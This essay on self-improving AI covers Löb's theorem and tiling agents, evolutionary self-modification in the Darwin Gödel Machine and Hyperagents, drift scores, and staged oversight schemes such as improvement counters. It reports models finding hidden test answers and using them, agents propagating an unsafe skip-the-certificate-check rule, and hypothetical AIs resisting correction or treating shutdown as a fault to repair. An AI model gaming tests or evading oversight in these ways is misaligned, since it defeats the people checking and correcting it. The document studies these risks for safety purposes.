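Suppose an agent uses a proof system T and follows one rule, which is to take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses T and follows the same rule. For any action b, the agent can read the successor's code and prove

$$\text{successor does } b \;\to\; \Box\,\text{Safe}(b).$$

Before it builds the successor, its own rule requires a proof of something stronger:

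$$\text{successor does } b \;\to\; \text{Safe}(b).$$

The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b), or "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each action the successor might take is safe, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor that can find things the agent can't.

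This is odd, because the agent relies on T for everything it does itself. If it found a proof that b was safe, it would do b at once. But it can't accept in advance that every such proof its successor finds will be right.

A programmer could add a special rule that lets the agent build any successor with the same proof system and the same safety rule, without asking for a proof. This lets the agent copy itself and run faster, but it would be acting on trust that its own reasoning can't justify. The rule also doesn't cover a successor that reasons in a new and better way, and a seed AI is supposed to invent such ways.

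The obstacle affects the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber argued that later rewrites won't be destructive because the machine makes its first rewrite only after proving it useful for all the rewrites that follow from it. This keeps bad rewrites out as long as the axioms are true. But if the new version will also rewrite itself whenever it finds a proof, the machine may have to prove that acting on those proofs will turn out well, which it can't do in general. It can still approve a successor as predictable as the lever-presser, but when it most needs an open-ended one, it may never find the required proof.

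### Counting down

The simplest escape uses a series of proof systems, each of which trusts the ones below it. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ has everything in T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. In general,

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \text{“for every } \varphi\text{, if } T_n \text{ proves } \varphi\text{, then } \varphi\text{”}.$$

This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because each new axiom is about the system below and not about the system that contains it.

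An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, since T₃ includes the statement that T₂'s proofs are reliable. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ has no system below it to trust, so it can't approve any successor of this kind, and the rewrites end after three.

An agent that starts at a higher level can rewrite itself more times, but it still runs out eventually. An agent at level one million gets a million rewrites. Logicians can also define a level called ω, above all the finite ones. An agent at level ω can choose a successor at any finite level, but that successor then has only a finite number of rewrites left. The most direct way to make the series endless is to have every system trust one below it, with no lowest system, but this leads to a contradiction.

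Each version can also prove fewer statements than the one before. This may not matter for everyday work, because very few practical questions depend on how many of these axioms a system has. Still, it is a strange result for a design that is supposed to grow more intelligent with every rewrite.

### The button that no one presses

Another way out is to find a system that trusts itself fully without breaking down. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that too much trust leads to a different failure, the procrastination paradox.

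Imagine an agent that has to make sure someone presses a button at some point. It doesn't matter when. Each day a new version of the agent takes over, and it may leave the button alone if it can prove that a later version will press it. Today's agent reasons as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will follow the same rule as I do.
2. It will either press the button or leave it alone because it has proved that a later agent will press it.
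3. Whatever we prove is true.
4. So someone will press the button tomorrow or later, and I can leave it alone today.

Tomorrow's agent and every agent after it reason the same way, so no agent ever presses the button. The conclusion in step 4 is false even though every agent can prove it. The failure comes from step 3, which relies on the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out. In the model that Fallenstein and Soares studied, the naive designs either put off an important task forever or ran into the Löbian obstacle.

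One possible reply is that no real machine has unlimited time. If the agents must press the button within 30 days, the agent on day 30 has no successor to rely on, so it presses. The paradox also disappears if delay reduces the value of pressing the button. If that value falls by 10 percent each day, today's agent does best to press it now. Both repairs work, but they change the task without fixing the reasoning. A person given the original task sees at once that the button will never be pressed if every agent leaves it to the next. A theory of reliable reasoning ought to explain how the person sees this, particularly if a system will rely on the theory in cases that are harder to check.

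Researchers found designs that handle both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary written after a MIRI workshop, reports that these solutions were "by no means satisfactory". It adds that having them made progress harder, because no simple examples remained on which they visibly failed.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about certainty, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that he did not show that such agents would trust their successors.

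In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a way for a system to know its own probabilities without contradicting itself. If P(φ) is the probability it gives to a statement φ, their principle is

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1.$$

If the probability the system assigns to a statement lies strictly inside a range, the system is certain that the probability is in that range. The system may still be unsure of the exact value, and this slight uncertainty prevents a paradox.

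To see why, let G be the sentence "the system gives G a probability below 60 percent". If the system gave G 50 percent, it would be certain that G was true, so it would have to give G 100 percent instead. If it gave G 70 percent, it would be certain that G was false, so it would have to give G 0 percent. The same reasoning rules out every probability except 60 percent. The system is then certain that its probability for G lies between 59.9 and 60.1 percent, but it can't tell whether that probability is below 60.

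An agent of this kind can trust its own judgement almost completely, which is more than T can do. But Christiano and colleagues showed only that suitable probabilities exist. No practical computer could calculate them, so an agent couldn't use them to check a successor.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, provides an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has worked them out. For example, it can learn to assign a probability of about 10 percent to the statement that some very distant digit of π is a 7. The algorithm treats each probability as the price of a bet in a market. Its central guarantee is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Any pattern in the statements' truth that an efficient program could detect must therefore show up in the prices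 eventually. This includes patterns in the algorithm's own future prices, so it eventually assigns reasonable probabilities to statements about its own reasoning.

Demski and colleagues start from logical induction in seeking a better theory of trust, but list several of its limitations. Its early beliefs can be almost anything, because the market hasn't had time to correct them. At any moment it gives probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement describing its whole belief state would be longer than any of them. It therefore has trouble reasoning about what it would do in each belief state it might reach, which an agent needs to do to decide whether to trust its later self. The algorithm also has no rule for choosing actions.

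### Trust between agents that maximise utility

*Understanding Trust* studies when an agent that maximises expected utility, rather than one that relies on proofs, would be content with its own later decisions. Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not want to modify the other when given the chance. The other agent can be its own later self or a person. An AI that doesn't want to interfere with people who are about to correct it trusts them in this sense.

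Many ordinary agents fail this test for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it will ask the agent for $10. On tails, it will pay the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent following most decision rules would refuse. An agent that foresaw this would rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay.

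Demski and colleagues therefore study agents that use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have committed to before it knew its situation. Such an agent pays the $10 without rewriting itself. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. They find the result unsatisfying because an agent that has chosen all its responses in advance never has to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

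The other version decides about one situation at a time. It is more realistic, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other self presses red, green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4. It therefore presses red, although pressing green both times would pay more, so it would have a reason to modify its other self.

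The main result covers agents of this second kind in situations without such traps. The agent only needs to know that it will follow the same decision rule later, not what it will do. From this, Demski and colleagues derive that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best action that leaves it unchanged. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted this kind of general reasoning about a successor, and it avoids the Löbian obstacle.

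However, the theorem requires that each modification change the agent's response to only one situation and not set off further modifications. A seed AI that redesigned its learning method would change its responses to nearly everything. The agent must also expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as it could get by picking the best option now, if it knew which that was. For instance, if it rates option A at 10 and B at 7, it must expect at least 10 from letting its later self choose. If it suspected that the later calculation might go wrong and expected only 9.5, it would rather force the choice of A now. Demski and colleagues concede that this requirement nearly violates their own principle that trust should not depend on prediction. They describe the results as mathematical sketches and expect even improved versions to remain "woefully unrealistic".

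### Whether practical systems need proofs

A critic can fairly conclude that the Löbian obstacle is a problem for a kind of machine nobody builds. Developers routinely improve large AI models without proving anything about them, and nobody knows how to write axioms that describe what a model's weights do or what "safe" means for it. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests.

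The main reason to want something stronger than testing is the number of rewrites. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging the system's goals, and nothing repairs the damage. After 1,000 rewrites, the goals have about a 90 percent chance of being intact. After 100,000, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. No practical amount of testing could show that each of 100,000 rewrites was safe enough, whereas a valid proof would hold in every case that meets its assumptions. But testing looks much better if people can find the damage and restore an earlier version, or if the system needs only a few dozen rewrites.

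Damage sometimes persists through later versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent improves another and can also change its own method of improvement. The experimenters included tasks with self-signed security certificates, which a browser would normally reject. The improving agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks without such certificates. Pu and colleagues conclude more generally that changing the method of improvement may invalidate earlier checks, a concern close to the one that led to the work on tiling.

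A proof requirement would have stopped this only if someone had thought to include certificate checks in the definition of safe behaviour. In that case, an ordinary test would probably have caught the fault too. Proofs have the largest advantage over tests when people can state exactly what they want but can't test every case, as with the rule that a system must never disable its own off switch.

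Programmers might also avoid the problem by not letting the system change its learning algorithm or the part that approves changes. The rest of the system can still learn a great deal, and the Löbian obstacle hardly arises because the system never has to judge a new version of its own judgement. But the system can't improve the fixed parts, so it isn't a seed AI, which by definition can redesign all of itself. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants a capable and safe system.

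One defender of the theory, writing in the LessWrong discussion of *Tiling Agents*, grants that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the Löb problem brings anyone closer to a Friendly AI, and that those who can build an AI may solve the problem as a side effect of something else. The contributor values the work because it poses a question precise enough that a proposed answer can fail. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives no reason to think that real systems will have the problem in this form.

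### Proving the wrong thing

A proof can only show that a rewrite serves the goal as the programmers wrote it. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the machine's total reward whenever a certain pair of input bits is "11". Suppose the programmers meant those bits to report that a customer is satisfied. If the machine finds a way to keep the bits at "11" without any customers, it can prove that this plan is better and will rewrite itself to carry it out. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the machine does best by becoming "dumb". If repeating one simple action forever brings the highest reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

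Like any system that preserves its goals, the machine would keep the mistake even after the programmers noticed the empty shop and proposed a better utility function. Ordinary software with the same fault might lose it by accident in a later version.

### Letting goals change slowly

Ben Goertzel, who had argued with Yudkowsky about self-modification in 2002, proposed in a 2024 paper that a self-modifying system need not keep its goals fixed. He would give it "metagoals", which are goals about how its other goals may change. Some metagoals steer the system towards a state in which further rewriting leaves its goals unchanged. Others let the goals evolve but control the pace. He favours a mixture of the two, with the balance depending on the situation.

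The mathematics comes from fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a repeated process settles down. The simplest is the contraction mapping theorem, which applies when each step brings any two starting points closer by at least some fixed proportion. Suppose a number from 0 to 10 represents how much weight a system gives to privacy, and each rewrite turns a weight w into 3 + w/2. A system that starts at 10 moves to 8, then 7, then 6.5, while one that starts at 0 moves to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25. Both approach 6, where a rewrite leaves the weight unchanged.

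The Löbian obstacle is less of a problem for this approach because the system doesn't have to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. But the approach needs a way to measure the distance between two sets of goals, and a reliable estimate of how each rewrite changes that distance. Both are hard to get, partly because a goal with one value missing may look very close to the right one.

The example also shows that a system can become stable without keeping its original goals. Both systems end at 6 whatever their programmers chose, because the rewriting process alone determines the end point. A system will settle near its starting goals if the process contracts only within a narrow range around them and never leads out of that range, so designers would have to show that this holds too.

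A limit on the pace of change has a similar weakness. If no rewrite may change the weight by more than 0.01, a thousand rewrites in the same direction can still move it from one end of the scale to the other. The limit does give people time to notice the drift and intervene, if the rewrites come slowly enough and the system still accepts correction.

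## Accepting changes by test instead of by proof

A self-modifying system that can't prove a change is useful can test it instead. It makes altered copies of itself, gives them all the same tasks, keeps the ones that score well and makes the next changes to those. Nobody has to write axioms or explain why a change helps. But later copies inherit everything from a successful copy, including changes that had nothing to do with its score.

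### Selecting skills and selecting goals

Selection works well for a sorting routine. A short program can check that the output is in order and contains the same records as the input. A routine that passes this check on many varied lists is probably sound, however it was produced.

Goals are different because they matter most in situations that haven't arisen yet. A variant whose goal is to help its programmers and one whose goal is only a high score may pass the same tests. If the second does slightly better, perhaps because it spends no effort on anything the tests ignore, selection will favour it. Variants that start as 1 percent of the population and leave 5 percent more copies than the rest each round will make up 57 percent after 100 rounds and over 99 percent after 200.

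Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that selfishness is an evolved trait, and that beliefs biased in the believer's favour evolve in social animals that deceive one another imperfectly. A programmer who writes an AI's goals by hand can leave such traits out, but breeding goals by competition may bring them back. If variants compete for computing time, for instance, and one can raise its rank by slowing down another, variants that do so will tend to win.

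The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued more broadly that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *The Selfish Machine* replies that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. This is a fair answer about survival drives, since programmers can choose not to reward them, but it doesn't remove the problem with scores. Dog breeders direct selection closely, yet breeding for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

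Selecting designs by test is easier to justify if programmers use it only for components whose whole job they can test, keep the goals and the tests out of the code that varies, and read the chosen design before using it. A seed AI makes all three conditions hard to meet, because it is supposed to be able to rewrite every part of itself and its later versions may be too complicated to read.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

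Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied selection to a program that writes code. They deliberately started with a simple agent that combined a fixed-weight language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The copy joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. A weak agent could therefore have strong descendants, and the best agent's lineage included two drops in score.

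The tests came from two collections of programming tasks. SWE-bench asks for changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

| Tasks solved | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

On Polyglot, the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5 when the test covered all the tasks. Some shrinkage is normal after picking the highest of many noisy scores. If 20 agents could each solve 30 percent of all such tasks, and each was tested on its own random sample of 50, the best score would average about 42 percent. But luck doesn't explain most of the improvement. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, which wasn't used to select it. When Zhang and colleagues switched both the starting agent and the best one to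 a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5 percent.

Two control experiments tested the method. In one, the starting agent made all the modifications, and the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the evolved agents had become better at modifying code, including their own. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest version, so one bad change held back everything after it.

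The successful changes were things a human programmer might add, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and using a model to choose the best. The agents could not change the underlying model, the rule for picking parents or the tests. The result supports the idea that a small program can usefully improve itself, but this one was built around a very large trained model that could already write code.

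Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, the loop could amplify the omission over many generations. A score can also rise without the ability it is supposed to measure improving. When other researchers reused the test setup in 2026, they found that it left the hidden tests and a model solution where the agents could access them. In some early runs, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the answers and used them. The weaker models in the original experiments may never have done so. This is a particular problem for self-improvement, because a test that is sound for one version may fail for a more capable successor.

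### When the improving procedure can change too

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed step that turns test logs into instructions for the next change. This step suits programming tasks because an agent that gets better at them also gets better at rewriting its own code. Getting better at a task such as writing poetry would not improve the agent's programming.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement procedure itself editable. A "hyperagent" is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, parent selection and scoring stayed fixed.

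In one experiment, the agents had to both predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score over five runs on separate test tasks.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
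| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did significantly better than the version with a fixed meta agent. Its advantage over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, but it didn't need a person to adapt it. The starting scores of zero exaggerate the progress. The starting agent failed on paper decisions because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one.

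The more informative experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving things in general. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and had them grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it modify the task agent for 50 rounds. The original meta agent did not raise the median score, while the evolved ones raised it by 0.63. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.62, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

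The evolved meta agents had written tools for this purpose. One tool kept a history of scores, and another kept notes. In one case, the notes recorded that one generation had been too harsh on papers and that a later correction had gone too far the other way, accepting 94 percent of them. The meta agent could then aim between the two with its next change.

This is a clear case of a system improving its ability to improve, the second premise in the argument for a seed AI, but it isn't evidence that the gains compound for long. In a further experiment, the system kept evolving on mathematics grading for 200 rounds with its meta agent free to change. It reached 0.640 when it started from the evolved hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from the original one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the head start had largely disappeared. Zhang and colleagues say that their results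 don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### An unsafe instruction that outlasted its benchmark

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler with a hidden flaw that it copied into every new version of itself, even when the source code was clean. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, asked whether something similar could happen to coding agents that rewrite themselves. Their experiment is the one with security certificates mentioned earlier in the discussion of proofs. The attacker could supply the benchmark but could not tamper with the agent or the model.

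They wrote two versions of a five-task benchmark. In the contaminated version, a program could pass only by skipping the certificate check. The clean version was identical except that a program could pass while keeping the check. Each agent evolved on one version and then attempted ten ordinary tasks, three times each. These tasks neither required nor suggested skipping the check.

In both runs of Hyperagents on the contaminated benchmark, the final agent wrote unsafe code in all 30 attempts, compared with none in both runs on the clean benchmark. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which improves itself by rewriting the instructions for its coder, had the same result. The meta agents had turned a trick that was reasonable on the test servers into a general rule, and the task agents applied it everywhere.

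Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent of each kind and let it continue evolving on various benchmarks. The table shows how many solutions out of 30 were unsafe afterwards.

| Further evolution on | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contaminated benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
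| A benchmark aimed at this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark didn't help because unsafe code passed it as easily as safe code, so no variant gained anything by dropping the instruction. The general security benchmark included a task on the missing check, but the task's wording didn't reliably trigger the bad instruction. Only a benchmark written by people who already knew about the fault made much difference. Even then, SICA kept a conditional form of the instruction, and only Hyperagents removed it completely.

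Review by other models was unreliable. SICA's committee of three model-based reviewers comments on every change, but it let the instruction through. In one run, the improving agent called the new rule bad security practice, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording. Roesner and Kohno tried adding a reviewer specifically to veto security problems. It approved the first change, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, then objected in the next generation, after which the agent's code was safe.

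The original Darwin Gödel Machine tells its agents to look for general improvements instead of task-specific ones, and the attack succeeded only after the experimenters changed that instruction. Even then it failed with two of the three models they tried. They ran only one or two evolutions per condition, and every task in the benchmark encouraged the fault. No one knows whether a few bad tasks among thousands of ordinary ones would have the same effect.

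### Can a drift score detect a change of goals?

Instead of testing for particular faults, one could try to measure how far a system has moved from its starting point. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, defined a Goal Drift Index for this purpose. It compares a later answer with the first one and adds up four differences, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{words}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{format}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}$$

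The first term uses a numerical representation of each answer's meaning. The second compares how often words occur, the third compares features such as length and the use of lists, and the last compares the overall spread of recent answers with the spread at the start. The weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 came from a small set of answers that people had labelled as drifting or not.

The test used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model. It answered 189 questions and revised each answer for up to 20 cycles, with feedback after each cycle. Quality rose by 18.3 percent on programming, 16.8 percent on mathematics and 3.8 percent on a test of truthfulness. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas, below the threshold.

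These numbers are weak evidence about goals. The index measures how much the answers changed, and a good revision may change an answer a lot. If a model replaces a clumsy program with a correct one in a different style, the four differences might be 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, giving an index of 0.51, which sets off the warning. If the model instead changes "only with the owner's permission" to "even without the owner's permission", the differences might be 0.05, 0.1, 0 and 0.05, giving an index under 0.05.

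The truthfulness results show the same weakness in the average drift score. Sahoo and colleagues also checked each answer against explicit rules, and counted 91 cases of fabrication and 48 of overconfidence on the truthfulness questions. Yet average drift on those questions was 0.354, hardly more than in mathematics, where the answers broke no rules.

The experiment also didn't test a system that rewrites itself, because the "successor" in each cycle was the same model with a new prompt. Sahoo and colleagues expected more drift without their safeguards but didn't test this. They also give two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that settled within the limit, 27.5 percent and 91.5 percent. They acknowledge that the index measures distance from the starting behaviour, so it would not reveal a model that was misaligned from the beginning. An index like this may alert people to changes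 worth checking, but it can't prove that a successor has kept its goals.

### Direct evidence and inference

Pu and colleagues call self-improvement recursive only if the system can revise the procedure that produces its updates and then use the revised procedure for later updates. Their survey separates three things that are easy to confuse: findings from such systems, findings from related systems, and risks that nobody has yet tested.

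By this definition, the transfer experiment with Hyperagents is direct evidence about capability, and the contamination of Hyperagents is direct evidence that such a system can pass an unsafe change on to its successors. But the change Roesner and Kohno documented was to the task agent's instructions. The experiment doesn't show a system corrupting its own method of improvement, which could be worse because the system would use the corrupted method to make every later change.

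Much of the other evidence, including SAHOO's, comes from systems that don't revise their improving procedure. Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its safety training, and false entries in an agent's memory can redirect what it does. It is reasonable to expect similar problems in a recursive system, but their size and persistence are unknown. The concern that a system might weaken its own auditing or its programmers' ability to restore an earlier version is so far only theoretical.

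Pu and colleagues found that the tests of reused improvement procedures in the work they reviewed focused more on gains in ability than on whether safety constraints survived and people could still intervene. As one remedy, they recommend paired continuations, in which two copies of the same version of a system continue on equal budgets, one with the old improvement procedure and the other with the new one. If only the copy using the new procedure began breaking rules, that procedure would be the likely cause.

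### What passing a test says about a successor

A test can prove that a successor has a fault, but a pass gives weaker information. If a successor behaves safely in 30 independent trials, its failure rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. These calculations assume that the trials resemble the situations the successor will meet later, which is least likely for a system that is gaining new abilities. A successor that recognised the test and wanted to be accepted could pass it whatever its goals were.

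The result also depends on who does the testing. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which the scores that systems gave themselves stayed nearly perfect while their performance on sealed tasks was poor or getting worse. An outside audit that could accept or reject changes improved the results with all six models. This is a good reason to keep the test outside the system's control.

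A passing test result can also go out of date. For example, a program that saves time by reusing stored answers is safe while everyone may see every answer, but becomes unsafe once some answers are private, even though its code and score haven't changed. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) found this type of failure in 22 of 48 histories of self-improving programs, where old scores kept unsafe programs in use. In all 22, the archive already contained a correct alternative. A correct final version also doesn't show that earlier versions ran safely, and a system that acts in the world while it improves may cause harm before it is fixed.

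When several versions shared a failure, editing the original program gave better results than editing the version that had failed, although the advantage depended on which model did the editing. Keeping early versions of a system therefore gives programmers a better option than repeated patching, provided they notice the fault and the system lets them go back.

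## Growing the system in supervised stages

Programmers would have less to undo if they grew a system in stages and checked each stage before starting the next. Yudkowsky planned Friendly AI this way in 2001. Under his plan, the AI should already have whatever would prevent a mistake by the time it could make that mistake. For example, an AI that can't yet deceive anyone doesn't need to understand why deception is wrong, but it should learn this before it can plan a deception.

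### Teaching before the ability arrives

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn about Friendliness as it would learn anything else, from cases where the concept makes a visible difference. A programmer might type "You have been Friendly" after some actions and "You have not been Friendly" after others. This teaches the AI only to link its actions with the programmer's keystrokes. The AI next learns from the programmer's corrected typing errors, then from her factual mistakes, and after that it learns the rules of reasoning that make her beliefs worth following.

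Obedience to corrections would develop in a similar way. A very young AI would follow a simple reflex, in which the latest instruction replaces earlier ones. Later it would learn that the reflex makes sense because someone who changes an instruction has probably found a mistake. It could then recognise an exception, which is that it should check with the programmers first if a short new statement would overturn much of what they had said before.

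The goal structures have their own timetable, which depends on what the AI can do:

| Once the AI can do this | It needs this |
|---|---|
| Resist changes to its supergoals, or see that a change would work against them | External reference semantics: uncertain supergoals, and a belief that the programmers usually know the right ones |
| Make decisions that depend on why the programmers' statements count as evidence | Shapers and anchors: knowledge of what causes people's moral views |
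| Understand its own design, or discover something that undermines its whole moral outlook | Causal validity semantics: the ability to treat its goal system as a possible mistake |
| Think with any real general intelligence | All of these, with shapers it fully understands and tested practice in judging causes |

Some structures can also come too early. Programmers can't give causal validity semantics to an AI that doesn't know it has source code or that someone wrote it. Yudkowsky advised companies to add each structure one stage before the AI would need it. For the moral content, he recommended doing the tenth of the work that would bring nine-tenths of the benefit. But he wanted a project aiming for superintelligence to work at least two stages ahead and teach the AI as much about Friendliness as it could represent.

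The timetable assumes that the programmers know which stage the AI has reached. An AI might work out that it should protect its goals before it has occasion to resist a correction, and until then its behaviour would look the same. Working ahead allows for some error of this kind, but a lead of one stage would be too small if the AI's abilities rose by two stages overnight.

### Practice on simulated failures

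Programmers can prepare an AI only for problems they have thought of, and its success with those is weak evidence that it could handle unexpected ones. Yudkowsky proposed addressing this with a "wisdom tournament", in which the AI solves a problem again with part of its knowledge or ability switched off.

For example, an AI with causal validity semantics could ask what it would have done if it had found a fault in its goal system before it had those semantics. Since it now knows the right answer, it could easily invent a rule that produces that answer, but this would teach it nothing. It has to find a general method that it could plausibly have had at the time. Because a program can suppress its own memories, it can work on the same problem repeatedly and collect several such methods.

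The most demanding tournaments would test the AI's goals. The AI would work out how it would behave on unreliable hardware, with false information about facts and ethics, with tempting arguments that the end justifies the means, and with "an instinct to kill and destroy". Running a copy in that condition would create the hostile AI that the exercise is supposed to prevent, and Yudkowsky did not trust a software sandbox to hold it. His best idea was for the AI to imagine a "shadowself" whose thoughts it could see in full without revealing any of its own. The AI would stop the exercise if the shadowself began planning to get out. Yudkowsky admitted he wasn't sure how to solve this problem.

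He also wanted two layers of safeguards, one for problems twice as bad as anyone expected and another for problems ten times as bad. If the weaker layer ever failed, the project should give up wisdom tournaments, perhaps permanently, even if the stronger layer contained the problem. The weaker layer's failure gives an early warning only if the two layers fail for different reasons. If both depend on the AI's ability to recognise a hostile thought, one blind spot could defeat both. Tournaments about goals require a mature AI that can predict itself accurately, so they offer little protection during its early growth. A young AI can still use tournaments to practise ordinary reasoning, with its goals left unchanged.

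### The improvements counter

This teaching takes time, and the AI might improve itself too quickly for the programmers to finish. When a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on how much computing power the AI has and how well it rewrites its own code, not on how much it has learned about Friendliness. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a "controlled ascent", in which the AI slows its self-improvement until the programmers have caught up.

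The simplest version requires no understanding from the AI, so programmers could add it even to a system as primitive as Eurisko. The program counts every new or improved heuristic, every successful change to a setting and every discovery as one improvement. Suppose that a normal day brings 1,000. When the programmers have looked at the system and found nothing wrong, they press a button that marks everything up to half an hour ago as reviewed. The system responds to the number of improvements still unreviewed:

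| Unreviewed improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers receive an early notice |
| 50,000 | Self-improvement stops, and the system calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The system saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts the system down if it is still running |

The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 allows for automatic learning that continues after the system has stopped looking for improvements. The emergency code is there in case the system fails to follow its own instructions. The program checks the total after every improvement, which takes almost no computation. At 1,000 improvements a second, the system would reach 50,000 in 50 seconds, and an hourly check might not happen until it had made 3.6 million.

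Suppose that the programmers all go on holiday for two weeks. At the normal rate, 14,000 improvements build up before they return, so they receive the early notice on day 10 and nothing else happens. But if the daily number doubles every day from day 8, the total is 37,000 by the end of day 11 and reaches 50,000 about ten hours into day 12. Self-improvement then stops until someone comes back to look.

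Yudkowsky also described a cruder counter that acts when 50,000 improvements occur within 24 hours. In the same example, it would not act until just after the middle of day 13, when about 105,000 improvements would have gone unreviewed. It would never stop a system that made a steady 49,000 improvements a day.

Either counter can miss a major improvement. Suppose on day 4 of the holiday the system finds a much better way of inventing heuristics, which makes every later change ten times as useful. The counter records this as one improvement. If the system still makes 1,000 changes a day, it can make about 47,000 more before the counter stops it, which would equal 470 days of progress at its earlier rate. Yudkowsky acknowledged this gap, and that an AI might reach general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He recommended the counter anyway because it is easy to build and would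 catch most of what a better safeguard would.

The review button has a weakness too, because someone can press it without understanding what has changed. Staff at Anthropic already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. At that pace, a counter would either stop the work constantly or lead people to approve changes they hadn't read.

### Why the system has to agree

The counter has the same weakness as any restriction the AI sees no reason for. Once the AI could notice that it had been switched off for eight hours, it might treat the shutdown as a fault to repair. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a maturing AI to have its own reason to slow down.

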